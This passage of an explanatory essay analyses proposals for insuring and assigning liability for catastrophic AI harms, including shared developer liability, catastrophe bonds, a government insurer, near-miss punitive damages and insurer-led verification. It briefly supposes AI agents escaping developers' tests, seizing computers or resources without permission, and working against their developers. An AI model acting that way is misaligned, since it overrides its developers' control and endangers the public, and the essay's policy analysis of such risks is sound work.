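Insurers have enough money to cover a loss like the blackout, but they are unwilling to commit much of it to AI. Trout reports that US property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe. The $15 billion that victims of the blackout would still need is less than 2 percent of that. Some airlines and nuclear operators have policies in the low billions of dollars.

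One reason is that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up its limit. The insurer will pay $100 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will have fewer than 20 claims in at least 199 years out of 200, and $190 million will cover them. But if the only cause of loss is the failure of an AI model that all the customers use, they will all claim in the same year. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

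| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed to pay claims in 199 years out of 200 | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Extra capital beyond the expected payout | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Cost of that capital, at 5 percent a year | $4.5 million | $495 million |
| Premium, as a share of the limit | about 1% | about 6% |

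The premium is almost six times as high, although each customer's risk is the same. An insurer that can't raise the $9.9 billion has to sell fewer policies or lower the limits.

Correlation also makes the risk harder to estimate. If customers failed independently, the insurer would see about ten claims in the first year and get a rough idea of the true rate. If they would all fail together, it would probably see no claims for a long time. Ten years without a claim would be 90 percent likely if the yearly chance of failure were 1 percent, and 60 percent likely if it were 5 percent. A cautious insurer would therefore charge as if the chance were 5 percent.

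Insurers can sometimes price a catastrophe well without much data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. Trout says this was roughly right, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. But insurers had years to study a reactor design, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

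### Prices and the $500 million ceiling

Insurers suggested to Trout an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, which would be $30–50 million for a $500 million policy. As the example shows, an insurer that must hold nearly the whole limit in reserve could charge 6 percent for a risk of only 1 percent, so the price does not mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every 10 to 17 years.

That price and Trout's $500 million ceiling come from conversations, not from policies anyone has sold. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company, but he completed the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it.

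Coverage for less extreme harm could grow much faster. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperated on data, standards and monitoring. They treat catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure, as a separate problem.

If a developer bought $500 million of coverage, the victims of the blackout would still be $14.5 billion short. Several proposals address losses that large. Friedman would make other developers pay. Reti and Weil propose selling part of the risk to investors in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Trout would have the government act as insurer in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Weil also proposes making developers pay for near misses in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan.

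| Proposal | Who pays | When | Up to what amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | other frontier developers | when the responsible developer can't pay | no stated cap |
| Catastrophe bonds | investors, in return for yearly payments from developers | when an event defined in the contract happens | $350–500 million at first, perhaps $3–5 billion later |
| Government insurer | developers through fees, and taxpayers if the fees fall short | fees for each training run, compensation after a disaster | no stated cap |
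| Near-miss damages | the developer that had the near miss | after a smaller accident that could have been far worse | whatever the developer can pay |

### Making rivals pay

Friedman bases his proposal on insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay what it owes its policyholders. Similarly, if a frontier developer failed, the other developers would pay what it owed its victims, with riskier companies paying larger shares. A formula would estimate each company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

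Suppose the developer in the blackout owes the full $160 billion but pays only $30 billion, and its four rivals split the remaining $130 billion in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. They would owe $52 billion, $39 billion, $26 billion and $13 billion. A rival with only $5 billion would go bankrupt over an accident it did not cause. If the award covered only the victims' financial needs, the four would owe $15 billion altogether, and the smallest share would be $1.5 billion. Nuclear operators also share the cost of each other's accidents, but the law caps what they owe for each reactor, whereas Friedman proposes no cap.

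The developer that causes the accident still can't lose more than its $30 billion. With the risk curve used earlier, it would spend $0.41 billion a year on safety, the same as without the plan. Any improvement has to come from its rivals, who now bear an expected loss of $4.3 billion a year. If they could get it to spend the best amount, $2.08 billion, their expected loss would fall by $3.5 billion. The developer would be only about $0.9 billion worse off, because lower expected damages would offset part of its extra spending. The rivals could therefore pay it to be more careful and still be much better off.

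Friedman expects this kind of cooperation. Developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, or form a jointly owned insurer, as many large US law firms have done. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But rivals would need to see one another's secrets to know who was being careless. They would also gain customers whenever they persuaded a competitor to delay a product, so it could be hard to tell a demand for more safety from an attempt to weaken the competition.

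The formula for dividing the bill gives developers little incentive to be careful. A developer could lower its share by training smaller models or earning less, but not by monitoring its models better.

Friedman also considers making the rivals pay before the responsible developer runs out of money, because he worries that its bankruptcy might interrupt important safety research or send its staff to less careful companies. But if the rivals started paying after the first $10 billion, the developer in the example would spend nothing on safety, because its first dollar of spending would save it only 50 cents. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan, which would restore much of the incentive if the developer stayed in business long enough to repay it.

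### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose that a developer set up a separate legal entity that sells bonds to investors, such as hedge funds, and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a specified catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

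Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger:

- Court-awarded damages are an accurate measure of what the developer owes, but victims may wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows quick payment.
- Total AI losses across the industry avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but they weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

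A measurable event may not match the harm it is supposed to represent. An agent might shut down a power grid without acquiring any unusual resources, so the victims would get nothing from the bond. Another agent might take over thousands of computers and hurt nobody, and the investors would still lose their money. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when the event occurs, then having a court decide whether to release it.

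They estimate the price by assuming that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. Investors in catastrophe bonds want more than their expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so the coupon is

*coupon = 2% + m × 2%*

where *m*, the risk multiple, is between 4 and 6. This gives 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

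The 2 percent is a guess, since nobody knows how likely a trigger would be. The $10 million is also a guess about what developers would be willing to pay, and it looks low now that Anthropic earns about $180 million a day. If each of the five developers paid $100 million, the same prices would support about $3.6–5 billion. But investors may not supply that much, because a disaster that triggered the bonds would probably also cause AI stocks to crash, and they could lose on both at once, which rarely happens with hurricanes.

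The coupon is higher than the 6 to 10 percent that insurers suggested to Trout, so developers would probably buy ordinary insurance first and add bonds once insurers refused to sell more. The advantage of bonds is that the money is already there when the disaster happens. Bonds worth $5 billion would cover a third of what the blackout's victims would still need.

To encourage care, Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to the coupon based on an independent rating of the developer's safety. At the initial size, the surcharge would be too small to matter much. If a better rating cut the coupon from 14 to 10 percent, a developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year, while the developer in the blackout underspends on safety by about $1.67 billion a year. Publishing the ratings could have a larger effect than the surcharge if customers and regulators also used them.

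### A government insurer

Trout argues that the government already stands behind catastrophic AI losses, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. He proposes that it charge developers for this in advance, through a mandatory fee each time they train a model above a certain size. The government would cover losses that private insurers can't.

The fee should equal the expected loss. In the blackout example, suppose the government takes over the developer's whole liability and charges a yearly fee equal to the chance of a blackout times $160 billion. The developer would then choose the best safety budget, $2.08 billion, and pay a fee of $1 billion.

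This works only if the fee falls when the developer takes more care. Trout criticizes the fees nuclear operators used to pay for government coverage because they depended only on each plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. If nothing else affected the fee, the developer would have a reason to train smaller models but none to spend on safety, since the government would pay for any disaster. The government would also have to take each developer's precautions into account when setting the fee.

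A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would estimate the probabilities. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems but want low fees. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common.

For example, suppose 30 percent of the experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 100, but the experts' average prediction was that only 20 percent would. The experts who gave that answer get a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each expert can expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

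Trout would exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and most respondents would be independent experts. A developer could still exaggerate the risks its rivals pose to raise their fees. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if most experts sincerely misjudge the risk, the fees will be wrong.

Trout would use the fees to support safety research that benefits every developer. Under a matching method called quadratic financing, the total funding for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

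Suppose three developers share the benefits of the same research, as in the earlier example, and each bears the full expected loss through its fee. The best total research spending in that example was $3.18 billion. With quadratic financing, each developer would contribute $0.35 billion and the government would add $2.12 billion. But the remaining risk would be so low that the three fees would raise only $1 billion. Taxpayers would have to fund the rest of the government's share, and no fee revenue would be left to compensate victims.

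No one could be compensated after human extinction, so for that risk the fee works as a tax. Trout's plan is therefore one of the few that could charge a developer for such a risk before anything goes wrong.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would instead use the courts. Some harms would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working, so no lawsuit could make the developer pay for them. Weil would have courts charge the developer for the risk of those harms when a smaller accident reveals it. If an AI agent escaped and cut power to a town for an hour, the residents would receive damages for their losses plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that could have happened.

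The formula is

*D = E / q*

*E* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *q* is the probability of a smaller accident that a court can deal with, and *D* is the punitive damages for each smaller accident. Dividing by *q* makes up for the times when the developer takes the risk and no such accident happens.

The blackout would cause $130 billion more harm than the developer can pay for. With a 5 percent chance of a blackout each year, the expected uncompensated harm is $6.5 billion a year. If near misses have a 50 percent chance each year, the developer should pay $13 billion in punitive damages for each one, which averages $6.5 billion a year.

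The frequency of near misses matters because the developer can't pay more than it has. The table assumes that precautions reduce near misses and blackouts in the same proportion, that courts know how common each is, and that the near misses themselves do little damage. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Near misses per blackout | Punitive damages for each | What the developer can pay | Yearly safety spending |
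|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.41 |
| 1 | 130 | 30 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 30 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 2.08 |

With ten near misses for every blackout, the developer chooses the best safety budget even though it could not pay for a blackout. With four, its budget is still very close to the best. Either budget is a large improvement on the $0.41 billion it would spend otherwise, and neither requires insurance or help from other companies.

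The method is much weaker for extinction. One of Weil's examples is a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, assuming a population of eight billion. Even if near misses were 50 percent likely, the punitive damages for each would be $162 billion to cover both risks, which is more than Anthropic has.

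Courts would also have to decide which harms count as impossible to compensate. Weil thinks current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, although he used $1 trillion in his original paper. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that proved it could insure more.

### Would courts award them?

Trout objects that near-miss damages would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that current law is an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, $13 billion in punitive damages would be 260 times as much.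 An award of nine times the damage would be $450 million, far too little to change the developer's behavior in the example.

Trout also doubts that courts could tell which accidents indicate a risk of catastrophe. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is probably weak evidence of whether the same company's agents could attack a power grid. Weil would impose the largest damages when the precautions that prevent an accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. An agent's escape from a test, as in the incidents of July 2026, is a good candidate. But some catastrophes may happen without a similar, smaller accident first, and the developer would never pay for the risk of those.

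Another objection is that juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and their awards would vary widely. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. Experts for each side would testify, and the jury would consider only what the developer should have known about the system when it released it, not how likely AI is to destroy the world. He adds that individual awards need not be accurate as long as they are right on average.

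That defense fails when awards can exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose juries award nothing in nine near misses out of ten and $130 billion in the tenth. The average award is the correct $13 billion, but the developer can pay only $30 billion, so it pays an average of $3 billion. A developer would not gain from this variation if it were charged a fee set in advance.

Trout's last objection is that damages are a vague signal, so a developer might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. A survey question about a particular disaster would show the developer more clearly which risk to reduce. Weil sees an advantage in letting developers work that out. He argues that neither governments nor developers yet know how to build safe AI systems, and that liability gives the job of finding out to the companies with the most expertise. If a developer thought a system had a one-in-a-million chance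 of causing human extinction, Weil would want it to wait for better safety methods.

However, the effect of the threat of damages depends on what the developer believes. A company that wrongly thinks its system is safe will expect few near misses and ignore the threat, but it would still have to pay a fee charged before training. Near-miss damages also don't compensate the victims of a later catastrophe, and could leave less money for them. After paying $13 billion for a near miss, the developer in the example would have only $17 billion left for the people harmed in a blackout.

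## Does more insurance make developers safer?

Insurance could make developers more careful or less. A developer may take less care once an insurer covers its losses, a problem called moral hazard. But the insurer then has money at stake, so it may charge careless developers more, inspect them, refuse to renew a policy until they fix a problem, or pay for safety research. Trout calls this influence the insurer's regulatory effect and asks when it outweighs moral hazard.

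### Adding $20 billion of coverage

The developer in the blackout has $30 billion of payable assets and spends $0.41 billion a year on safety. Suppose it buys $20 billion of coverage from an insurer that can see every precaution and charges exactly the expected payout. Each precaution now protects the $30 billion and also lowers the premium, so the developer acts as if it had $50 billion to lose and spends $0.92 billion a year (ln 2.5). The yearly chance of a blackout falls from 3.3 to 2 percent, and the expected harm falls from $5.3 billion to $3.2 billion.

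With a flat premium, safety spending stays at $0.41 billion because a blackout still costs the developer $30 billion. The policy pays victims another $20 billion but doesn't make a blackout less likely.

A flat premium is worse for safety when the developer could have paid for the accident itself. Suppose an accident would do only $30 billion of harm, with the same risk curve, and the insurer pays the first $20 billion. Without insurance, the developer bears the whole loss and spends the right amount on safety, $0.41 billion. With insurance, it can lose only $10 billion, so it spends nothing on safety.

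The table shows yearly safety spending in billions of dollars. With a partly adjusted premium, the developer gets back half of what its precautions save the insurer.

| Insurance | Accident costing $160 billion | Accident costing $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| $20 billion, flat premium | 0.41 | 0 |
| $20 billion, partly adjusted premium | 0.69 | 0 |
| $20 billion, fully adjusted premium | 0.92 | 0.41 |
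| Best amount for society | 2.08 | 0.41 |

For the $30 billion accident, even a perfect premium only returns safety spending to its level without insurance, because the developer already had the right incentive.

### When the insurer's influence wins

Trout builds his framework on the point that insurance can make a company safer only if something was already making it too careless. He therefore looks for reasons why companies in an industry take too little care, then asks whether their insurers are able and willing to counter those reasons.

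Limited assets are the textbook reason, but Trout does not think they are the main problem for the largest AI developers. The blackout example only partly supports him. A developer with $130 billion would spend close to the best amount on preventing the original blackout, but far too little on preventing one that killed 100,000 people.

Trout gives more weight to competition for customers. Developers have a commercial reason to stop their models from inventing facts, because customers dislike unreliable products, but preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Startups also have to grow quickly to keep their investors, so falling behind a competitor may worry them more than a possible lawsuit. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a company in this position takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

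Trout's evidence for neglect includes reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence suggests that developers spend too little on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from competition. Trout doesn't estimate the size of any of the problems he ranks, so the ranking rests on his judgment.

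Trout concedes that premiums alone would not solve the problem of developers racing each other. A developer that pays a premium equal to its expected losses faces the same choice as before between spending on safety and spending on growth. The insurer has to do more, such as refuse to cover any developer that skips certain tests. It can be strict because it has no interest in which of its clients wins. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety, not the best level.

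Insurers may also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. In the earlier example, three developers benefit equally from the same research. If nobody else paid for it, an insurer with $20 billion of coverage on just one of them would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. An insurer that covered all three would have $60 billion at stake and would spend $1.10 billion. If the three developers owned the insurer, they would also count the $30 billion that each of them has at stake, and would spend $2.01 billion. The best total spending is $3.18 billion.

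Overconfidence is the other problem Trout emphasizes. The frontier AI industry is young, has never had a catastrophe, and attracts founders who like risk. Insurers have more practice with rare disasters, and regulators make insurers plan for some of them. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A blackout with a 2 percent yearly chance is common enough to affect that amount, but a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance might add little or nothing to it.

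Insurers can also overlook a danger. They had not planned for the September 11 attacks or the long business closures during COVID-19. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have thought of them, and he would require AI insurers to search regularly for new threats.

### Where insurers make an effort

People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. An insurer can afford to send engineers to a company with a $500 million policy, but not to 5,000 shops with $100,000 policies.

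Whether insurance makes developers safer also depends on the kind of accident. Customers already push companies to make products safe for their own use, so insurers can add less there. Trout thinks insurers can add the most in preventing catastrophes that harm third parties. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Trout reports that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped slightly. For large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, insurance seems to have reduced harm.

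With car insurance, the effect on safety depends heavily on monitoring. One study found strong evidence that drivers took more risks once they had insurance. In another, US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. They were safer than average to begin with, so reckless drivers might improve less.

Insurers are less effective at preventing deliberate attacks. When a company improves its computer security, criminals may just attack a less protected company instead, and attackers change their methods to get around new defenses. This limits what an insurer could do about criminals who use an AI model to attack a hospital. Insurance is better suited to the risk that an AI agent escapes from its developer's own test, because the developer controls the conditions that make an escape possible.

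### Nuclear insurers and inspections

American Nuclear Insurers sells the liability coverage that US reactor owners must carry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adjusts each plant's premium using a safety rating from its inspections. Because it has a monopoly on this coverage, its engineers can reduce a plant's risk without the insurer then losing that plant to a competitor.

Its record before 1979 is less encouraging. Reactor owners already had its coverage when a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. Since 1975 they had also been liable for a share of the damage from one another's accidents, much as Friedman proposes for AI developers. Yet they created no effective way to police one another until after the meltdown. Trout thinks the prospect of paying only after a disaster may be too distant to make companies cooperate.

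After the accident, plant owners realized that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). The mutual sells only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once leaked damaging information about a plant owner to federal regulators to force out two of the company's top executives.

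Critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90 percent while each plant's output has risen, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. The record shows that an insurer can employ specialists, inspect a complicated technology and base its prices on what they find. But we can't tell from it how many accidents the insurers prevented, because all US reactor owners had to buy coverage and there is no uninsured group to compare them with. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island and could shut down a plant that ignored the institute's advice.

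The mutual is an imperfect model for liability insurance because it covers owners for damage to their own plants, and owners have more reason to protect their own reactors than strangers. Reactor owners in 1979 were also mostly regulated utilities that sold power in separate areas, so they could share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers. AI developers, however, compete for the same users.

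Cooperation can also hide problems. After the meltdown, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal failures at both companies. Other reactor owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended before more came out. An AI mutual that wanted to protect the industry's reputation might have the same reason to keep an accident quiet.

### What went wrong in cyber insurance

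Cyber insurance is in some ways a closer comparison for AI insurance, and its record is worse. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers did little to make their clients safer and that AI insurers will probably do no better.

Cyber insurers struggled at first because they lacked data on attacks. State laws required companies to report stolen personal data, but companies could usually keep other attacks secret, so most early policies covered only data breaches. As insurers covered more kinds of attack, criminals kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many clients' premiums doubled or tripled.

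Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that might cover whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Competitors offered quick and easy assessments, so an insurer that insisted on a thorough one could lose business. Most premiums ended up depending on a client's revenue and industry, which gave clients little financial reason to improve their security.

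Insurers also didn't always know which precautions worked. Their claims records often left out which safeguards a client had in place, partly because lawyers kept investigators' findings secret. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this problem to be worse with AI. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to study.

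Trout replies that many cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies that already hold the relevant data. Insurers have also agreed on some precautions to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that AI accidents will involve an intelligent opponent less often than cyber incidents do, unless the AI systems themselves work against their developers.

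These changes address the complaint about questionnaires better than the complaint about results. Scanning shows that insurers can observe their clients, but not that insured companies suffer fewer attacks. Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums in claims. That is good evidence that they charged enough, but not that their clients were safer, because an insurer can make money on careless clients by charging a high price.

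High premiums can still reduce harm by limiting risky activity. Suppose each new AI product adds $50 million a year to an insurer's expected payouts, and the insurer charges that amount regardless of the developer's precautions. The developer will drop a product that earns only $30 million a year before insurance. Although the premium gives the developer no reason to make its other products safer, it will release fewer products overall. Trout thinks this would help because competition probably leads developers to release too much, too soon.

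Schwarcz and Wolff would start with reporting rules instead. They say regulators lost about 20 years by assuming insurers would collect data on cyberattacks. They support California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. The law caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That amount would hardly matter to the developer in the blackout, so the law has to work mainly by revealing information.

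Trout also wants reporting rules, so the two sides disagree more about what insurers would do afterwards than about what governments should do first. Better data would help insurers price common accidents, but they would have to rely on tests and models to price a catastrophe that has never happened. This is why the nuclear comparison matters so much to Trout's case.

### Insurers in place of auditors

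Several recent bills would have private organizations check the safety of AI developers. The government would license these independent verification organizations, and developers would usually choose and pay them. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because companies that issued securities could shop around for a good rating. The government could revoke a lenient auditor's license, but it would need experts to recognize bad audits, and its lack of such experts is a main reason for using private auditors.

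Weil would have insurers verify developers' safety and write safety requirements into their policies. The government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an auditor, but they would lose money if they approved a dangerous system. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned down a building.

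Policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time. An insurer would base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and how widely customers use the models. It would charge extra for systems that are hard to evaluate, so a developer could save money by being more open. Changes such as training a more powerful model or letting the public download a model would trigger a new assessment.

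Weil expects competition among insurers to make their prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. This argument is convincing for accidents that happen every year or two, but less so for rare ones. In the blackout example, a fair premium for the $20 billion policy is $400 million a year. An insurer that charged half as much would have an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without a blackout. It would win customers and look successful, and the employees who set the price might have left before a claim arrived. Developers would also choose their insurers, so insurers could face pressure to keep inspections light, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe in cyber insurance.

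Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so beyond some point it is judgment-proof too. Suppose a safeguard would cut the blackout's harm from $160 billion to $60 billion but leave its probability at 2 percent a year. It would save society $2 billion a year in expected harm. But the developer and its insurer would lose their combined $50 billion either way, so neither would gain by paying for it.

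To address this, he proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, making them liable for false ones, and having public officials oversee the risks that premiums leave out. That oversight would bring back some of the need for government expertise that his plan was meant to avoid, though for fewer risks.

Weil also argues that many precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. Better containment during tests, for example, could prevent small break-ins as well as large ones. That seems right for escaped agents, but it is less clear for safeguards meant mainly to stop someone from making a biological weapon, because they may prevent few of the small claims that insurers pay for.

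### Bills and laws on private verification

Two of the measures Weil discusses had reached different stages by the end of July 2026.

| Measure | Status at the end of July 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | introduced in July with support from both parties, not yet law | the largest developers must hire licensed verifiers, who audit their risk management and report to federal overseers |
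| Connecticut's AI law | enacted in spring 2026 | a pilot lasting several years, in which the state may approve up to five verifiers |

Under the Connecticut pilot, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. Weil prefers this to complete protection, which would encourage a developer to do whatever earns the certificate and ignore cheaper or better ways to reduce risk. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

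Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor pays no claims if its judgment turns out to be wrong. Weil would amend the act to require insurance.

### Deductibles and insurers that developers own

Whether requiring insurance improves safety depends on the policy's terms as well as the amount of coverage. A deductible, for example, has to be large compared with the damage from an accident to encourage safety spending. In the $30 billion example, if the premium is flat and the insurer pays up to $20 billion above the deductible, the developer would spend nothing on safety unless the deductible was more than $20 billion.

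Trout argues that even small deductibles can change behavior a lot. The experiment he cites studied health insurance, where patients repeatedly decide whether to see a doctor. A developer facing one enormous accident is in a very different position, so a small deductible would probably do more to prevent frequent, minor accidents than to prevent a catastrophe.

Trout would also stop developers from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its parent company. The table compares a captive with an outside insurer in the blackout, in billions of dollars.

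| How the developer meets a $20 billion requirement | Most it stands to lose | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Captive funded from its existing assets | 30 | 0.41 |
| Outside insurer, flat premium | 30 | 0.41 |
| Outside insurer, fully adjusted premium | 50 | 0.92 |
| Captive funded with new money from shareholders | 50 | 0.92 |

If shareholders put in new money, a captive improves safety as much as a perfectly priced policy and more than a badly priced one. The case for banning captives therefore depends on the other problems Trout describes. A captive answers to its parent, so it is unlikely to slow the parent down in a race, question its optimism or pay for research that helps its rivals. If outside insurers wouldn't do these things either, the case for a ban is much weaker.

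Trout thinks a ban would also protect smaller developers. If the richest companies insured themselves, too few customers might remain for insurers to offer catastrophe coverage to the rest.

### Mutuals and compulsory pools

A ban on captives helps only if someone else will sell the coverage. Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return any surplus to its members, so premiums should be lower, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. No single member would control the board. Federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, although a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competing developer.

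A mutual with five or six members could not easily spread a catastrophic loss. The surviving members would in effect pay most of a $20 billion claim, unless the mutual had bought insurance of its own. Members would also be judging the safety of their competitors. The nuclear mutual covers many more plants, and its members compete much less with each other.

If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout would have the government make insurers offer coverage through a joint underwriting association. He expects such a pool to charge more, have a worse relationship with developers and invest less in safety than a mutual would. But it would make coverage available, and the threat of a pool might persuade developers to form a mutual. Either the mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly, so it would keep more of the benefit from its own research.

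An insurance monopoly has a drawback under negligence. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in the industry, so if one insurer covers every developer and pays for research that raises the standard, any client that falls behind becomes easier to sue. The insurer may therefore prefer to help careless clients catch up without pushing the best ones further. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the client was careless, so it gains more from preventing accidents. Trout favors strict liability for AI catastrophes partly for this reason.

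### Insurers strong enough to pay

Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial strength rating, such as an A or better from the rating agency AM Best. Without this rule, a weak insurer could win customers with low premiums and then fail when a catastrophe came. The rule would also give insurers a reason to resist pressure from developers for cheaper coverage, because an insurer that underpriced its policies could lose its rating and its right to sell them.

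The rating measures whether an insurer can pay its claims, not how well its engineers can find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Requiring an A rating could also delay a new mutual, which would first have to raise a lot of capital. Lawmakers could let the mutual start with a lower coverage limit and raise the limit as its capital grew, but victims would have less protection in the meantime.
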